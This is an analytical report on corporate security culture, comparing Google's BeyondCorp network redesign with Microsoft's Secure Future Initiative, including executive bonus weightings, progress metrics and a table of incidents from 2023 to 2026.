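| Collect a password and code on a fake login page | Security key | Malware on the employee's own laptop |
| Log in from an outside computer | Device certificate and inventory | A compromised laptop that the company has enrolled |
| Exploit an old flaw on an employee's laptop | Trust tiers | A flaw with no patch yet |
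| Move from one laptop to the rest of the company | Access proxy and access control engine | Anything that the laptop's user may open |
| Forge tokens with a stolen signing key | Token database and key rotation | Theft of a genuine token |
| Put malicious code into production | Second-person review | A harmful change that the reviewer misses |

### How far Aurora was the cause

Walker said in his 2022 speech that Aurora led to BeyondCorp, but Ward and Beyer did not mention the attack in the first BeyondCorp paper. They wrote that staff were using more kinds of devices in more places and that companies were moving to cloud services, so relying on a perimeter around the office network no longer made sense. They added only that "Google's experience" had shown that trust in internal networks was misplaced.

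Google probably started BeyondCorp when it did partly because of the Aurora attack, and continued for a decade partly because it made remote work easier. Work was under way within about two years of the attack, which fits Walker's account. Walker also said that Google wanted a network suited to the way people were already starting to work.

The link to Aurora is weaker for Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. Google announced the team in 2014, more than four years after Aurora, and other events could have contributed to its creation.

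Press reports in 2010 also claimed that Google was phasing out Windows on employees' computers because of Aurora. If so, it doesn't seem to have removed Windows completely. In 2016, Osborn and colleagues listed Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing Windows networks, among the possible sources for the device inventory, and in 2018 King and colleagues gave a Windows feature as an example of how to protect login credentials. Changing operating systems would not have fixed the main weakness, because an intruder on a Mac could have used the old network's wide access just as well. BeyondCorp instead set requirements that any operating system had to meet.

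In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that American and British intelligence agencies were tapping the private cables between Google's data centres. Google now automatically encrypts the traffic between its services on those cables. BeyondCorp, which mainly governs employees' access to applications, was already under way when the leaks appeared. But the leaks also supported its premise that internal networks shouldn't be trusted, and they may be part of the experience that Ward and Beyer had in mind.

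### Whether other companies could afford it

King and colleagues acknowledge that the full programme "requires significant resources", and Google had unusual advantages. It already preferred applications that run in a browser, which are the easiest to put behind a proxy. It built the proxy by extending software it already used for its public services, and it had the engineers to write whatever was missing. A company that relies on older desktop software would have many more of the cases that took Google until 2023.

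Google's staff say that other organisations can do the same, though they have an interest in saying so because Google sells products based on BeyondCorp. Much of Google's effort went into replacing an old network while tens of thousands of people were using it. A younger company would probably need less effort, because it has less to replace and can now buy an access proxy instead of building one.

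Some parts of Google's approach are cheap for any company. Google gave each employee about two security keys, and KrebsOnSecurity listed a basic one at $20 in 2018. At that price, a company with 500 employees would pay $20,000 for two keys each. King and colleagues also suggest starting by checking each device against the inventory before granting access. This keeps unknown computers out even if the company never builds the more elaborate tiers.

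### Whether architecture counts as culture

There is some truth in the objection that Google changed its network and left its culture alone. If culture means what people decide when security conflicts with convenience, BeyondCorp took many of those decisions away from them. Escobedo and colleagues write that the system is invisible to the vast majority of users. An engineer who restarts a laptop to regain access to the code review tool does not necessarily care more about patches than before.

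For most staff this hardly matters, because their laptops get patched either way. Google also made several safe choices the easier ones. Security keys were faster than codes, and working without a VPN was simpler than working with one. Waiting for employees to value security more would have taken much longer, with less certain results.

Even with the new design, Google's managers still had to decide whether to pay for the difficult cases, refuse a convenient exception or tell a finance team to change its software. They put off these choices between security and other work for years, although the new network was already running.

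## Making executives and staff answerable

Google's managers neglected the last stage of BeyondCorp for years, and nothing in Google's account suggests that any of them lost a bonus over it. In 2024 Microsoft tried to give its leaders and staff a personal reason not to delay security work. It tied part of executives' bonuses to security, added security to every employee's performance review and appointed deputy security chiefs to work with its product divisions.

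### Security in executives' bonuses

In May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board called its security culture inadequate, Microsoft promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on "our progress in meeting our security plans and milestones", but didn't say how large a part. According to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in a written submission in June that security would decide one-third of the "individual performance" portion of executives' bonuses in the fiscal year that began on 1 July.

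That is a much smaller share of the whole bonus. Microsoft publishes the weights in its proxy statement, which discloses top executives' pay to shareholders before they vote. According to the 2024 statement, *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, 70 per cent of Nadella's cash bonus depends on revenue and operating income and 30 per cent on individual performance, so security counts for 10 per cent. For the other four executives whose pay Microsoft publishes, the two portions are equal, so security counts for about 17 per cent.

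Microsoft merged two older categories of individual performance, one about products and one about customers, to make room for security. It didn't change the weight of revenue and profit, so executives gained a reason to care about security and kept their full reward for growth.

The independent directors score Nadella, and a committee of directors scores the other executives. The payout for each category can range from zero to 200 per cent of its target. For revenue, Microsoft publishes the threshold, the target and the result in billions of dollars. For security, it publishes only a list of things the directors may consider, such as faster repairs, lower risk, customer trust and a "security mindset culture", so outsiders can't tell what would count as failure.

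The directors gave Nadella 140 per cent for security in the year to June 2025. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) lists their reasons. He had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to SFI and made measurable progress in all six of its areas of work. He had also launched a security programme with European governments, worked with government leaders on new threats, and helped more than 700 rural hospitals in the United States.

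Most of these are actions Microsoft took, and the help for hospitals does not affect whether an intruder could forge a login token. The directors cited no measure of how often attackers or testers had got in. They may have seen such figures privately, but shareholders had no way to check the score.

### How much of Nadella's pay depends on security

Nadella's target pay for fiscal 2025 came to $60 million:

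| Part of his pay | Target | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Cash bonus, financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus, security | $0.75 million | The directors' judgement |
| Cash bonus, products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million | The directors' judgement |
| Cash bonus, culture | $0.75 million | The directors' judgement |
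| Shares | $50 million | Revenue growth in four parts of the business, then adjusted for shareholders' returns compared with other large companies |

Security made up 1.25 per cent of the total. The parts that depended on financial results came to $55.25 million, about 74 times the security part.

His security score of 140 per cent earned him $1.05 million of his $9.56 million cash bonus. A score of zero would have reduced the bonus to $8.51 million. The maximum score would have earned him another $450,000.

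Azure's growth can change Nadella's pay by much more than security can. Growth in Azure, Microsoft's main cloud business, decides 35 per cent of his share award. In fiscal 2024 the target was growth of about 26 per cent, and each percentage point above that added roughly 14 per cent to the Azure part of the payout. Each year's results count towards a third of each of three overlapping awards, so if each award were worth $50 million, one extra point of Azure growth would have earned him shares with a target value of about $2.5 million. The most he could earn for security in fiscal 2025 was $1.5 million.

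In fiscal 2024, Microsoft executives who cared only about their shares would have had little reason to think that the company's security failures mattered. Cloud revenue grew 23 per cent and shareholders earned a return of 32 per cent, in a year that covered the disclosure of the Storm-0558 intrusion, a second intrusion by another state's hackers and the Board's report. These results are evidence against the argument that growth already reflects security because customers will leave a company that can't protect them.

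The other executives are in a similar position. In fiscal 2025, Smith's security target was about $417,000, and the directors raised his target share award by $4 million, citing a review of what competitors pay.

The only other executives whose pay Microsoft published that year were Smith and the finance, sales and marketing chiefs. It did not publish the pay of Charlie Bell, the head of security, or of the executives who ran Azure and Windows engineering. Linking pay to security probably matters most for people in those jobs, because they decide whether a repair or a feature comes first. Shareholders can't see whether any of them lost pay over security.

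Nadella's pay fell by about 6 per cent to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, cited a report that a 5 per cent fall in revenue from Xbox games and services had helped to lower his cash bonus. (These totals exceed $60 million mainly because accounting rules value the shares differently.)

### The bonus Nadella gave up

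Microsoft's largest disclosed security penalty came before security had its own category. Under the normal rules for fiscal 2024, Nadella had earned a cash bonus of $10.66 million. He asked the directors to reduce it to reflect his personal accountability for security, and they paid him $5.2 million.

The chief executive's $5.46 million cut was more than three times the most he could lose in a year under the new security category. It was also public and came from the company's top executive, which made it harder for his deputies to argue that security was someone else's problem.

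The cut to Satya Nadella's cash bonus is limited evidence that Microsoft's directors held him answerable. They agreed to it only after he proposed it, and they had rated his individual performance at 151.67 per cent of target in the year of the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, praising his "exceptional leadership". They paid the other four named executives in full. The cut also didn't apply to Nadella's shares, which were worth far more than the bonus.

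The next year the directors judged him on security separately for the first time, and his average for individual performance was again 151.67 per cent, probably by coincidence. Security was his lowest score, 20 points below the one for products and customers, but the gap was worth only $150,000.

Microsoft can also claw back bonuses it has already paid. The policy covers accounting restatements and cases where an executive committed, knew of or deliberately ignored a serious legal or compliance violation. A bad security decision would not necessarily qualify. For example, Microsoft took a serious risk when it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, but the Board did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

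### Security in every employee's review

In August 2024 Microsoft extended the idea to all its staff. Employees regularly fill in a performance review called a Connect and discuss it with their managers. According to *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority*, a news report from that month, everyone now had to describe in it what they had done for security, and executives also had to set their own security priority. Microsoft told staff that the rule "goes beyond compliance".

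Engineers were expected to consider security from the start of a design, follow established practices and ship products with safe default settings. For example, an engineer on the mail team could report having tested whether the system rejected the wrong kind of signing key, a check that Exchange Online lacked in 2023.

Managers judge employees' security work mostly from evidence the employees supply. Managers use these reviews when they recommend rewards, so someone with a weak entry on security could lose a bonus or a promotion. Microsoft has not published how often that happens, or whether anyone has lost a promotion because of security.

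A review like this works best for visible achievements, such as fixing 40 flaws. Persuading a team not to build a risky feature is harder to credit, because nobody knows how much harm it prevented and it may have annoyed a manager who wanted the feature. An accountant or a recruiter may have little to report beyond finishing a course and not clicking on suspicious links.

The manager may also be the person who wanted the feature. An engineer who delays a release for security reasons needs to know that the manager's own review will reward the delay too. It should, because the rule covers every level up to the executives, but in practice that depends on whether the manager's boss cares more about the release date.

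It is unclear whether the rule is still in force. In its April 2025 progress report, Microsoft said every employee had a security priority tied to reviews. In its July 2026 report, it called security a core responsibility for every employee but did not mention reviews. As evidence, it reported that more than 99 per cent of full-time staff had completed a mandatory course.

Nadella's message had also softened a little. In May 2024 he put security above everything else. In Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) he named three priorities: security, quality and AI innovation. The 2024 version would be more useful to an engineer whose AI feature has a security problem, because it makes clear that security comes first.

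### Deputy security chiefs and the risk register

Microsoft also changed who oversees security from week to week. In May 2024 it announced a group of deputy chief information security officers, who would work under the chief information security officer, then Igor Tsyganskiy, and with the engineering teams. That September it named the group the Cybersecurity Governance Council. The deputies cover the engineering divisions and some company-wide jobs, such as the role for acquired companies that Smith described to Congress.

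The deputies report on SFI directly to the senior leadership team, which reviews progress every week, and Microsoft's board reviews it every quarter. Microsoft also set standards for each of SFI's six areas and measures how closely teams follow them, so the executives should see which divisions are behind.

The deputies fill a gap in the SDL, whose security advisers worked with a product team only until release. A deputy stays with a division permanently and can keep asking why an old login system still has no automatic key replacement.

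Microsoft has not said publicly that the deputies can refuse a release, as those advisers could. In its May 2024 announcement, Microsoft made the deputies and the engineering teams "collectively responsible" for overseeing SFI and managing risks. Shared responsibility encourages cooperation but makes it harder to say who failed. If a deputy warns a division and the division goes ahead anyway, the deputy's main recourse is to tell the executives.

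That may be enough if the executives listen. The head of a division would be embarrassed to explain the same overdue repair to Nadella every week, and that may have more effect than 1 or 2 per cent of annual pay.

By July 2026 Microsoft was also using a central risk register, a list of known risks that normally records who is responsible for each one, how serious it is and when it is due for review. Microsoft has not described its own register in that much detail.

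Such a list could have helped in 2021, when staff stopped replacing the signing keys by hand. Someone could have entered the risk, named an executive to own it and set a review for three months later. The executive would then have had to finish the automation or knowingly accept the risk again.

A risk register would not have caught the missing key check in Exchange Online, because people can only register risks they have noticed, and the developers thought their code library already performed the check. A register also fills up with old entries if renewing them is too easy, much as happened with Google's exceptions to BeyondCorp. The most useful numbers would be how many serious risks are past their deadlines and how many times executives have extended those deadlines, but Microsoft doesn't publish either.

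According to press reports in 2026, Hayete Gallot, previously an executive at Google Cloud, replaced Bell as head of security. There is no sign that Microsoft meant this as a punishment. The programme now depends on someone who did not design it, so Microsoft will find out how much it depended on Bell.

### Pressure from outside

The timing of these measures suggests that Microsoft needed outside pressure to adopt them. It launched SFI in November 2023 but didn't announce that it would tie executives' pay to security until after the Board's report. Smith told Congress how much of that pay would depend on security when lawmakers questioned him about the company's failures.

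Microsoft postponed its screenshot feature, Recall, on 13 June 2024, the same day as the hearing. Insisting on the release that day would have been awkward, but the hearing may not have caused the delay, since security researchers had been criticising Recall for weeks.

Hearings are a limited check. The committee could embarrass Microsoft and get promises on the record, such as Smith's acceptance of every finding. But it had no staff inside the company to see whether engineers kept those promises, and members of Congress move on to other subjects.

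Government customers can apply more direct pressure by stopping their purchases. But Microsoft knows that a department using its systems for mail, documents and logins would need years to move. The company's growth in fiscal 2024 suggests that customers in general were no quicker to leave than web server owners were in 2001.

The Board cannot return to check on Microsoft, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. At the time, the Board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. It never had the power to make Microsoft do anything, but it had questioned Microsoft's staff, compared their answers with what customers and other providers reported, and noticed when the company failed to correct a false explanation. It had also recommended that CISA check the main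 cloud providers every year and publish the results, which would have given Microsoft a regular outside examiner.

Microsoft's own directors are now responsible for most of the routine checking. They can cut an executive's pay or replace the chief executive, but it is less clear that they know enough to do the checking well. In 2025 the committee that decides executives' bonuses had five members, including the heads of a bank, a drug company and an energy company. People with those backgrounds can ask good questions, but they would find it hard to tell whether an engineering report had left out an important system.

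The directors also change. Carlos Rodriguez, who chaired that committee when it created the security category, left in December 2025. Constantin reported that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, is due to leave after the shareholders' meeting on 8 December 2026.

Microsoft's shareholders vote on executive pay, but the vote is only advisory. In December 2024 more than 91 per cent of the votes backed the company's pay decisions. Shareholders brought six proposals of their own to the 2025 meeting, on subjects such as censorship, human rights and oil drilling, but none for an independent audit of SFI.

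The public mostly learns about Microsoft's progress from Microsoft. Outsiders, including researchers and attackers, will still find some of its failures, as the State Department did in 2023, but only after the weakness has become exploitable.

### Whether the incentives change decisions

The best argument for the pay link is that companies tend to do what their executives have to report on. Before 2024, a division head could miss a security goal without anyone mentioning it at bonus time. Now the directors have to discuss and score each senior leader's work on security at least once a year. Even a small bonus can matter if colleagues see the score as a sign of status.

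Microsoft's results fit this argument. By July 2026 it had brought phishing-resistant login to 99.97 per cent of its user-device pairs. The last few per cent of such a project are usually the most tedious, and Google's managers neglected them with BeyondCorp.

Other causes could explain the same results. By early May 2024, Microsoft had already enforced a second login step by default across more than a million of its internal cloud accounts and removed 730,000 unused or substandard applications. The first bonus year to include security started in July. Nadella's order, the weekly meetings and the fear of another Board report also put pressure on staff to improve security, and no comparable part of Microsoft went without the bonus.

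These incentives arguably produce good-looking reports instead of better security. Anyone who earns a bonus for progress has a reason to choose measures that are easy to count and certain to improve. In May 2024 Microsoft promised to protect "100%" of its user accounts, source code and production networks, among other things. These are worthwhile goals, but a division can get from 95 to 99 per cent by covering the easy systems and leaving the dangerous one for last. In 2023 attackers needed only one old Microsoft key and one missing check to get into government email.

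The training completion rate, above 99 per cent, is the clearest example. It shows that Microsoft can make employees finish a course, but not whether any of them later held back a release.

Microsoft's reasoning about pay also supports the sceptics. The directors justify giving Nadella $50 million in shares by arguing that pay steers executives towards long-term growth. If they are right, a package that ties 74 times as much pay to financial results as to security steers executives towards growth. If pay doesn't influence executives much, the security bonus doesn't either. The bonus could still signal what the directors want, but then its size hardly matters, and the example set by Nadella's cut matters more.

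Linking pay to security probably helped a little, mostly by keeping security on the agenda of busy people. The weekly reviews look more important, because they happen often enough to affect decisions that teams are still making. A list of launches that executives delayed or bonuses they lost because of security would be better evidence, but Microsoft has published nothing like that apart from Nadella's bonus.

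### Pay in the earlier programmes

The 2002 report that Microsoft would tie product engineers' pay to security suggests that Trustworthy Computing made some use of pay incentives. But the people who ran the programme give pay little credit for what followed. Lipner and Howard wrote about threat models, training, automatic tools and the final review, and in Lipner's account, the SDL became compulsory when Ballmer decided it in a meeting.

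The main sanction in that period was blocking a product's release. This affected a team immediately, whereas a bonus arrives months later, after a manager has weighed a person's security work against everything else they did that year.

Google's engineers also give pay no role in their account of BeyondCorp. Its software withdrew access from outdated laptops, so managers didn't have to judge whether the users cared about security. Some managers let the last stage of the move off the old network fall behind, and Google eventually used deadlines and appeals to senior management to get the remaining staff off it. Those measures are closer to Microsoft's weekly reviews than to its bonuses.

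## Judging whether behaviour changed

Microsoft has published four progress reports on SFI since September 2024, and most of the numbers in them have improved. Over the same period, attackers and researchers kept finding serious weaknesses in its products and cloud services. The numbers can improve while such weaknesses remain because most of them track work done by Microsoft's staff, and very few measure what an attacker could still do.

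### Activity, coverage and outcomes

An activity measure counts work, such as courses staff have finished or old applications they have deleted. A coverage measure shows how much of the company a control reaches. An outcome measure tracks what attackers or testers still achieve.

Microsoft could measure its response to the missing key check that let Storm-0558 into Exchange Online in three ways. It could count the developers it has taught to check tokens (activity), measure the share of tokens that go through code with the full check (coverage), or ask testers to forge tokens and count how many mailboxes they open (outcome). Only the last would directly test whether customers' mail is safe.

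Leaders can't manage a security programme by outcomes alone, because serious intrusions are rare, some go unnoticed for months, and a quiet year may just be luck. Coverage figures change every week, and managers can use them to see which team is behind. They are misleading only when a company presents them as proof that it is secure.

The headline figures that Microsoft published in July 2026 are nearly all activity or coverage:

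| Figure, July 2026 | Kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login on 99.97% of user-device pairs | Coverage | Who has the remaining pairs, and what they can reach |
| 732,000 resources, such as databases, closed to public access | Activity | How many are still open |
| 83% of build pipelines kept from unapproved packages | Coverage | Which products the other 17% build |
| Over 99% of full-time staff trained | Activity | Whether anyone works differently, and whether contractors took the course |
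| 1.4 million unused applications removed | Activity | How many staff create each year |
| 98.7% isolation of credentials between separate environments | Coverage | What the remaining credentials unlock |
| More than 350 rules for detecting attacks | Activity | How many real attacks they would catch |
| Over 90% of an AI reviewer's findings confirmed by engineers | Accuracy of a tool | How many flaws it missed |

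(A build pipeline is the series of automatic steps that turns source code into a running product. It often downloads packages of other people's code along the way.)

The count of 732,000 resources closed to the public came without a total, so it can't be used to measure coverage. It could be nearly all of the resources or half of them.

Deleting unused applications is useful, but the number deleted is an odd measure of progress, because if staff habits had changed, there should eventually be fewer to delete. Microsoft had removed 730,000 by 2024 and reported another 83,000 in November 2025. If the later figure of 1.4 million is a running total, it removed nearly 600,000 more in the following eight months. Microsoft may have searched harder, or staff may have kept creating applications and abandoning them.

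One of the older figures comes closer to measuring an outcome. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it had fixed 73 per cent of cloud vulnerabilities within a shortened deadline, and in November it reported 72 per cent. The company had widened the programme to cover more products and less severe flaws, so the flat rate may understate its improvement. Even so, Microsoft missed its own deadline more than a quarter of the time, and it left this figure out of its July 2026 highlights.

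Microsoft also surveys its engineers. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) gives a nine-point rise in their sentiment about security since February 2024, but not the questions or the scale. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* treats sentiment as an early sign of whether engineers will keep using a control or work around it. That is sensible, but engineers whose performance reviews now cover security may feel pressure to answer favourably.

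On the same page, Microsoft says it verifies the figures before publishing them, but outsiders have no way to check them. Practical 365, a site that advises administrators of Microsoft systems, found it "difficult to say from the outside" whether SFI was working. It also noted that Microsoft had promised quarterly reports. The four published so far came seven or eight months apart.

### Changes in what Microsoft counts

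Phishing-resistant login covered 92 per cent of Microsoft's "employee productivity accounts" in April 2025, 99.6 per cent of what the company called employees and devices in November, and 99.97 per cent of pairs of users and devices the following July. The percentages rose, but they aren't directly comparable because each measured something different.

The percentage protected depends on whether a company counts accounts or user-device pairs. Suppose nine of a company's ten employees have three protected devices each, and the tenth has one unprotected device. The company has protected 90 per cent of its accounts but 96 per cent of its user-device pairs (27 of 28). Microsoft's improvement is probably mostly real, since a change of unit alone is unlikely to raise the figure from 92 to 99.97 per cent, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is real.

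The pipeline figure appears to have fallen. In November 2025 Microsoft said the network isolation that keeps pipelines away from public package sites was about 89 per cent complete. Eight months later it reported that 83 per cent of pipelines couldn't reach unapproved sites. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference in its summary. Most likely it used a stricter definition or counted more pipelines, either of which would be to its credit.

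Token checks matter most for preventing another Storm-0558. In *Security above all else*, the May 2024 announcement that expanded SFI, Microsoft promised to use standard code libraries for logins in 100 per cent of its applications. In September 2024 it reported that the standard library checked 73 per cent of tokens. The reported share rose to 90 per cent in April 2025 and 94 per cent in November 2025.

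A high share of tokens can come from a small share of applications. If one busy mail system handled 94 of every 100 tokens and twenty small applications handled the other six, Microsoft could report 94 per cent after fixing one application out of 21. The small ones would probably include the oldest and least maintained, which would be attractive targets for an attacker.

Microsoft also softened its goals. In May 2024 it set 28 goals, 18 of which included the figure "100%". By November 2025 it had dropped that figure from its list of objectives and warned that objectives "might shift over time". This is reasonable in one respect, because a company that creates new systems every day will never reach 100% on any goal. But a team can now meet its target by persuading someone to change it instead of finishing the work.

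### What 0.03 per cent leaves exposed

Microsoft hasn't said in its summaries how many user-device pairs it has. In a company with 300,000 of them, 99.97 per cent coverage would leave 90 without phishing-resistant login, 99.6 per cent would leave 1,200, and 92 per cent would leave 24,000.

The reduction is worth a lot against an attacker who picks victims at random. Suppose the attacker sends a fake login page to the users of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. At 99.6 per cent coverage, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of those pairs is unprotected. At 99.97 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent:

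1 − 0.9997^1000 ≈ 0.26

The user still has to fall for the page, so the real risk is lower.

However, a capable attacker chooses targets deliberately, and the last 90 pairs are probably the ones that were hardest to convert, such as a machine in a laboratory or an administrator's account on an old system. If one of them belongs to someone who can change the login service, that pair matters more than the other 89 combined. A list of the remaining exceptions, with what each could reach, would be more useful to Microsoft's directors than a more precise figure.

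Even 100 per cent coverage would not have stopped Storm-0558's forged tokens.

### Slow progress on the 28 objectives

Microsoft also grades its objectives, which gives a less flattering picture than the percentages it highlights:

| | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached target | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| Near completion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |
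| The rest | 12 | 11 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

The first three rows total 16, 17 and 18 objectives in successive reports, a gain of only one each time, though some objectives moved up within those rows. By July 2026, 26 months after setting the goals, Microsoft had reached about one in nine of them.

The total number of objectives is slightly uncertain. Microsoft gave a total of 28 in both 2025 reports, but its online list for November 2025 has 29, apparently because Microsoft turned three network objectives into four. The summary of results in Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) gives no total and doesn't name the three objectives that reached their target. It also doesn't define "significant progress", so an objective could stay in that category for years.

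It would be unfair to read this as failure, because many of the objectives involve replacing old systems across a company that runs more than 20,000 cloud services from 134,000 code repositories, according to Russinovich in *Building security that lasts*. But the 99.97 per cent figure alone would give the false impression that SFI is almost finished.

Some of the less finished work addresses problems from past intrusions. In November 2025, only about 72 per cent of Microsoft's services fully met its standard format for security logs, and nobody knows how Storm-0558 got the key because logs were missing.

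### Old weaknesses and old decisions

Incidents are the main evidence of outcomes available to outsiders. It helps to know when the weakness behind each one was introduced. An incident caused by a weakness older than SFI mostly shows how slowly Microsoft is clearing its backlog. If the weakness is newer, staff have made the kind of mistake SFI was supposed to prevent.

Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state group, broke into Microsoft's systems in late November 2023, a few weeks after the company launched SFI. The group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step, then used the account to take over an old test application with broad access to the corporate network. Neowin's *Microsoft officially says it is "making security our top priority"* recounts that the group read the email of some of Microsoft's top executives and later obtained source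 code. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it publicly a week later.

This is weak evidence of whether the expanded SFI works, because Microsoft wrote the May 2024 goals partly in response to it. The later figures are more informative. Microsoft promised to remove every way an intruder could use one environment's credentials to enter another. Its measure of this isolation rose from about 94 per cent in April 2025 to 98 per cent in November and 98.7 per cent the following July. A related programme to remove excessive rights from applications was 78 per cent complete in November 2025, two years after the intrusion.

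In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents inside an organisation. As in the 2001 attacks, the flaws were in software that customers ran on their own servers. Chinese groups compromised at least 60 organisations, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration, according to Outlook Business' *Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Vulnerability to Breach 60+ Organisations*. The code was old, but the patch Microsoft issued that month was incomplete, and attackers got around it. They also copied secret keys from the servers, so they could return even after the owner had installed a working patch.

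Microsoft had promised "comprehensive and timely remediation" of flaws, but its first patch was not comprehensive. Its published measure would not have shown this, because the repair-time target covers only cloud vulnerabilities.

In September 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema published details of a flaw in Entra ID, the system that handles logins for Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft's services used special tokens to act for users, and an old interface failed to check which customer a token came from. Someone with a token from their own test account could have posed as an administrator at almost any other organisation. The security vendor Aviatrix lists the flaw's severity as 10, the maximum. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's private report in July and found no sign that anyone had used it.

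This is uncomfortably close to Storm-0558, because in both cases a missing check let a Microsoft service accept a token it should have rejected. The weakness predated SFI, and an outsider found it nearly two years into the programme. By then, the standard library was already checking about nine in ten of the tokens for Microsoft's own applications.

The worst evidence about Microsoft's culture concerned a staffing practice, not a software flaw. In July 2025, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for about a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers were not allowed direct access, so they gave instructions to Americans called digital escorts, who entered the commands. Many escorts did not know enough to recognise a harmful command.

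Somebody at Microsoft chose this arrangement, and others kept it going for 20 months after SFI began. If every escort had used a hardware key and an approved laptop, Microsoft's coverage figures would have looked perfect despite this arrangement. Microsoft had reported in April 2025 that all 14 of its deputy security chiefs had completed an inventory of risks. Either they missed this risk or someone accepted it. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems within days of the article, so the obstacle was not technical.

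### The incidents of 2026

A flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that lets administrators monitor their organisation's login systems, is better evidence about Microsoft's current habits, because developers introduced it more than two and a half years into SFI. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the flaw appeared on 23 July 2026, the same month as Microsoft's latest progress report. Microsoft found it 109 days later, on 9 November, and fixed it on 19 November.

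Attackers had used it to read administrators' email addresses and some details of their organisations, but they could not change anything. The main danger is that the attackers now know whom to target with fake messages (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*).

Microsoft did some things better than in 2023. It says it found the flaw itself, and it began notifying affected customers within two weeks. But ten days is a long time to fix a cloud service when Bell had said Microsoft could patch its cloud within hours. The company may have limited the damage before the final fix, but Faisal's account doesn't mention it.

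The same month, unknown attackers planted malware in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, and it reached users, according to the German news report *Microsofts KI-Framework verteilt Malware* (2026). Microsoft first released the toolkit in October 2025, after SFI began. The attack is therefore a test of SFI's promise to secure the software supply chain, the path that code takes from its authors to its users. The 83 per cent figure for pipelines covers the packages they download, not those they send out, and a pipeline that downloads only approved packages can still distribute a malicious one.

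In May there had also been a critical flaw in the service that issues Entra ID's login tokens. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reports that it exposed sensitive information to attackers who had not logged in. The flaw's age is unclear.

| Incident | Age of the cause | Promise it tests | Microsoft's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight Blizzard, from November 2023 | Older than SFI | No route from one environment into another | Told the public within a week of noticing, then set new goals |
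| SharePoint attacks, July 2025 | Old code, but a faulty patch from that month | Complete and prompt repairs | Issued emergency patches |
| China-based support engineers, reported July 2025 | Older than SFI | Users have only the access they need | Stopped using them for Defense Department systems |
| Entra ID flaw, published September 2025 | Older than SFI | Reliable token checks and removal of old systems | Fixed it within days and found no sign of use |
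| Flaw in the login token service, May 2026 | Unclear | Protection of login systems | Published it as a critical flaw |
| Malware in Agent Framework, November 2026 | Newer product | A secure software supply chain | Unclear |
| Entra Connect Health, July to November 2026 | Newer than SFI | Security first in design, and rapid detection | Fixed it and told affected customers |

Two newer failures don't prove that SFI has failed, because even very careful developers running 20,000 services would miss something. But Microsoft can no longer blame all its security problems on old systems.

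### Google's incidents after BeyondCorp

Google has had fewer public embarrassments of this kind, but it faces less scrutiny and doesn't publish regular progress figures, as Microsoft does for SFI. Three incidents test different lessons Google said it had learned from Aurora.

In March 2018 Google found that a fault in Google+, its social network, let outside applications read profile details that users had not made public. It fixed the fault but did not disclose it. In October the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal memo in which staff had warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google then announced that up to 500,000 accounts might have been affected and that it would close the consumer version of the network. It had found no evidence of misuse, but it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it had little evidence about earlier months.

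Google won praise in 2010 for disclosing an attack when other victims stayed silent. But in 2018 it took seven months to disclose a fault in Google+ that was unrelated to BeyondCorp. Google said the case did not meet its usual thresholds for telling users.

Linwei Ding's thefts are more relevant to a company with valuable AI secrets. Ding joined Google in 2019 as an engineer working on software for its AI data centres. According to the US indictment, he began copying confidential files in May 2022, including designs for Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them. He pasted the material into a notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Over about a year, he took more than 1,000 files and became involved with two technology companies in China.

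BeyondCorp would not have stopped this, because Ding was an approved employee on an approved device, opening files that his job allowed him to open. A hardware key would only have confirmed his identity. Tighter limits on who could open the files, or software that detected confidential text leaving the laptop in another form, could have stopped him.

Google's monitoring eventually detected some uploads, in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had saved the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google locked his laptop only after learning, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his past activity and found a year of earlier uploads. The indictment also alleges that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while he was in China.

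Google reported the case to the authorities. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The verdict doesn't establish whether Google's controls were reasonable, and Google has not published a review of why it missed the uploads for so long. In one sense the weakness was newer than BeyondCorp, because the AI chips and their software had become much more valuable while Google was building BeyondCorp.

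In the third incident, in June 2025, attackers got into a database of business customers that Google kept with the software company Salesforce, and took mostly basic contact details before Google cut them off. Google attributed the attack to a group that usually phones employees, poses as technical support and persuades them to approve a malicious application. If the group used its usual method, a hardware key wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the employee logged in to the real site and then approved the attackers' access.

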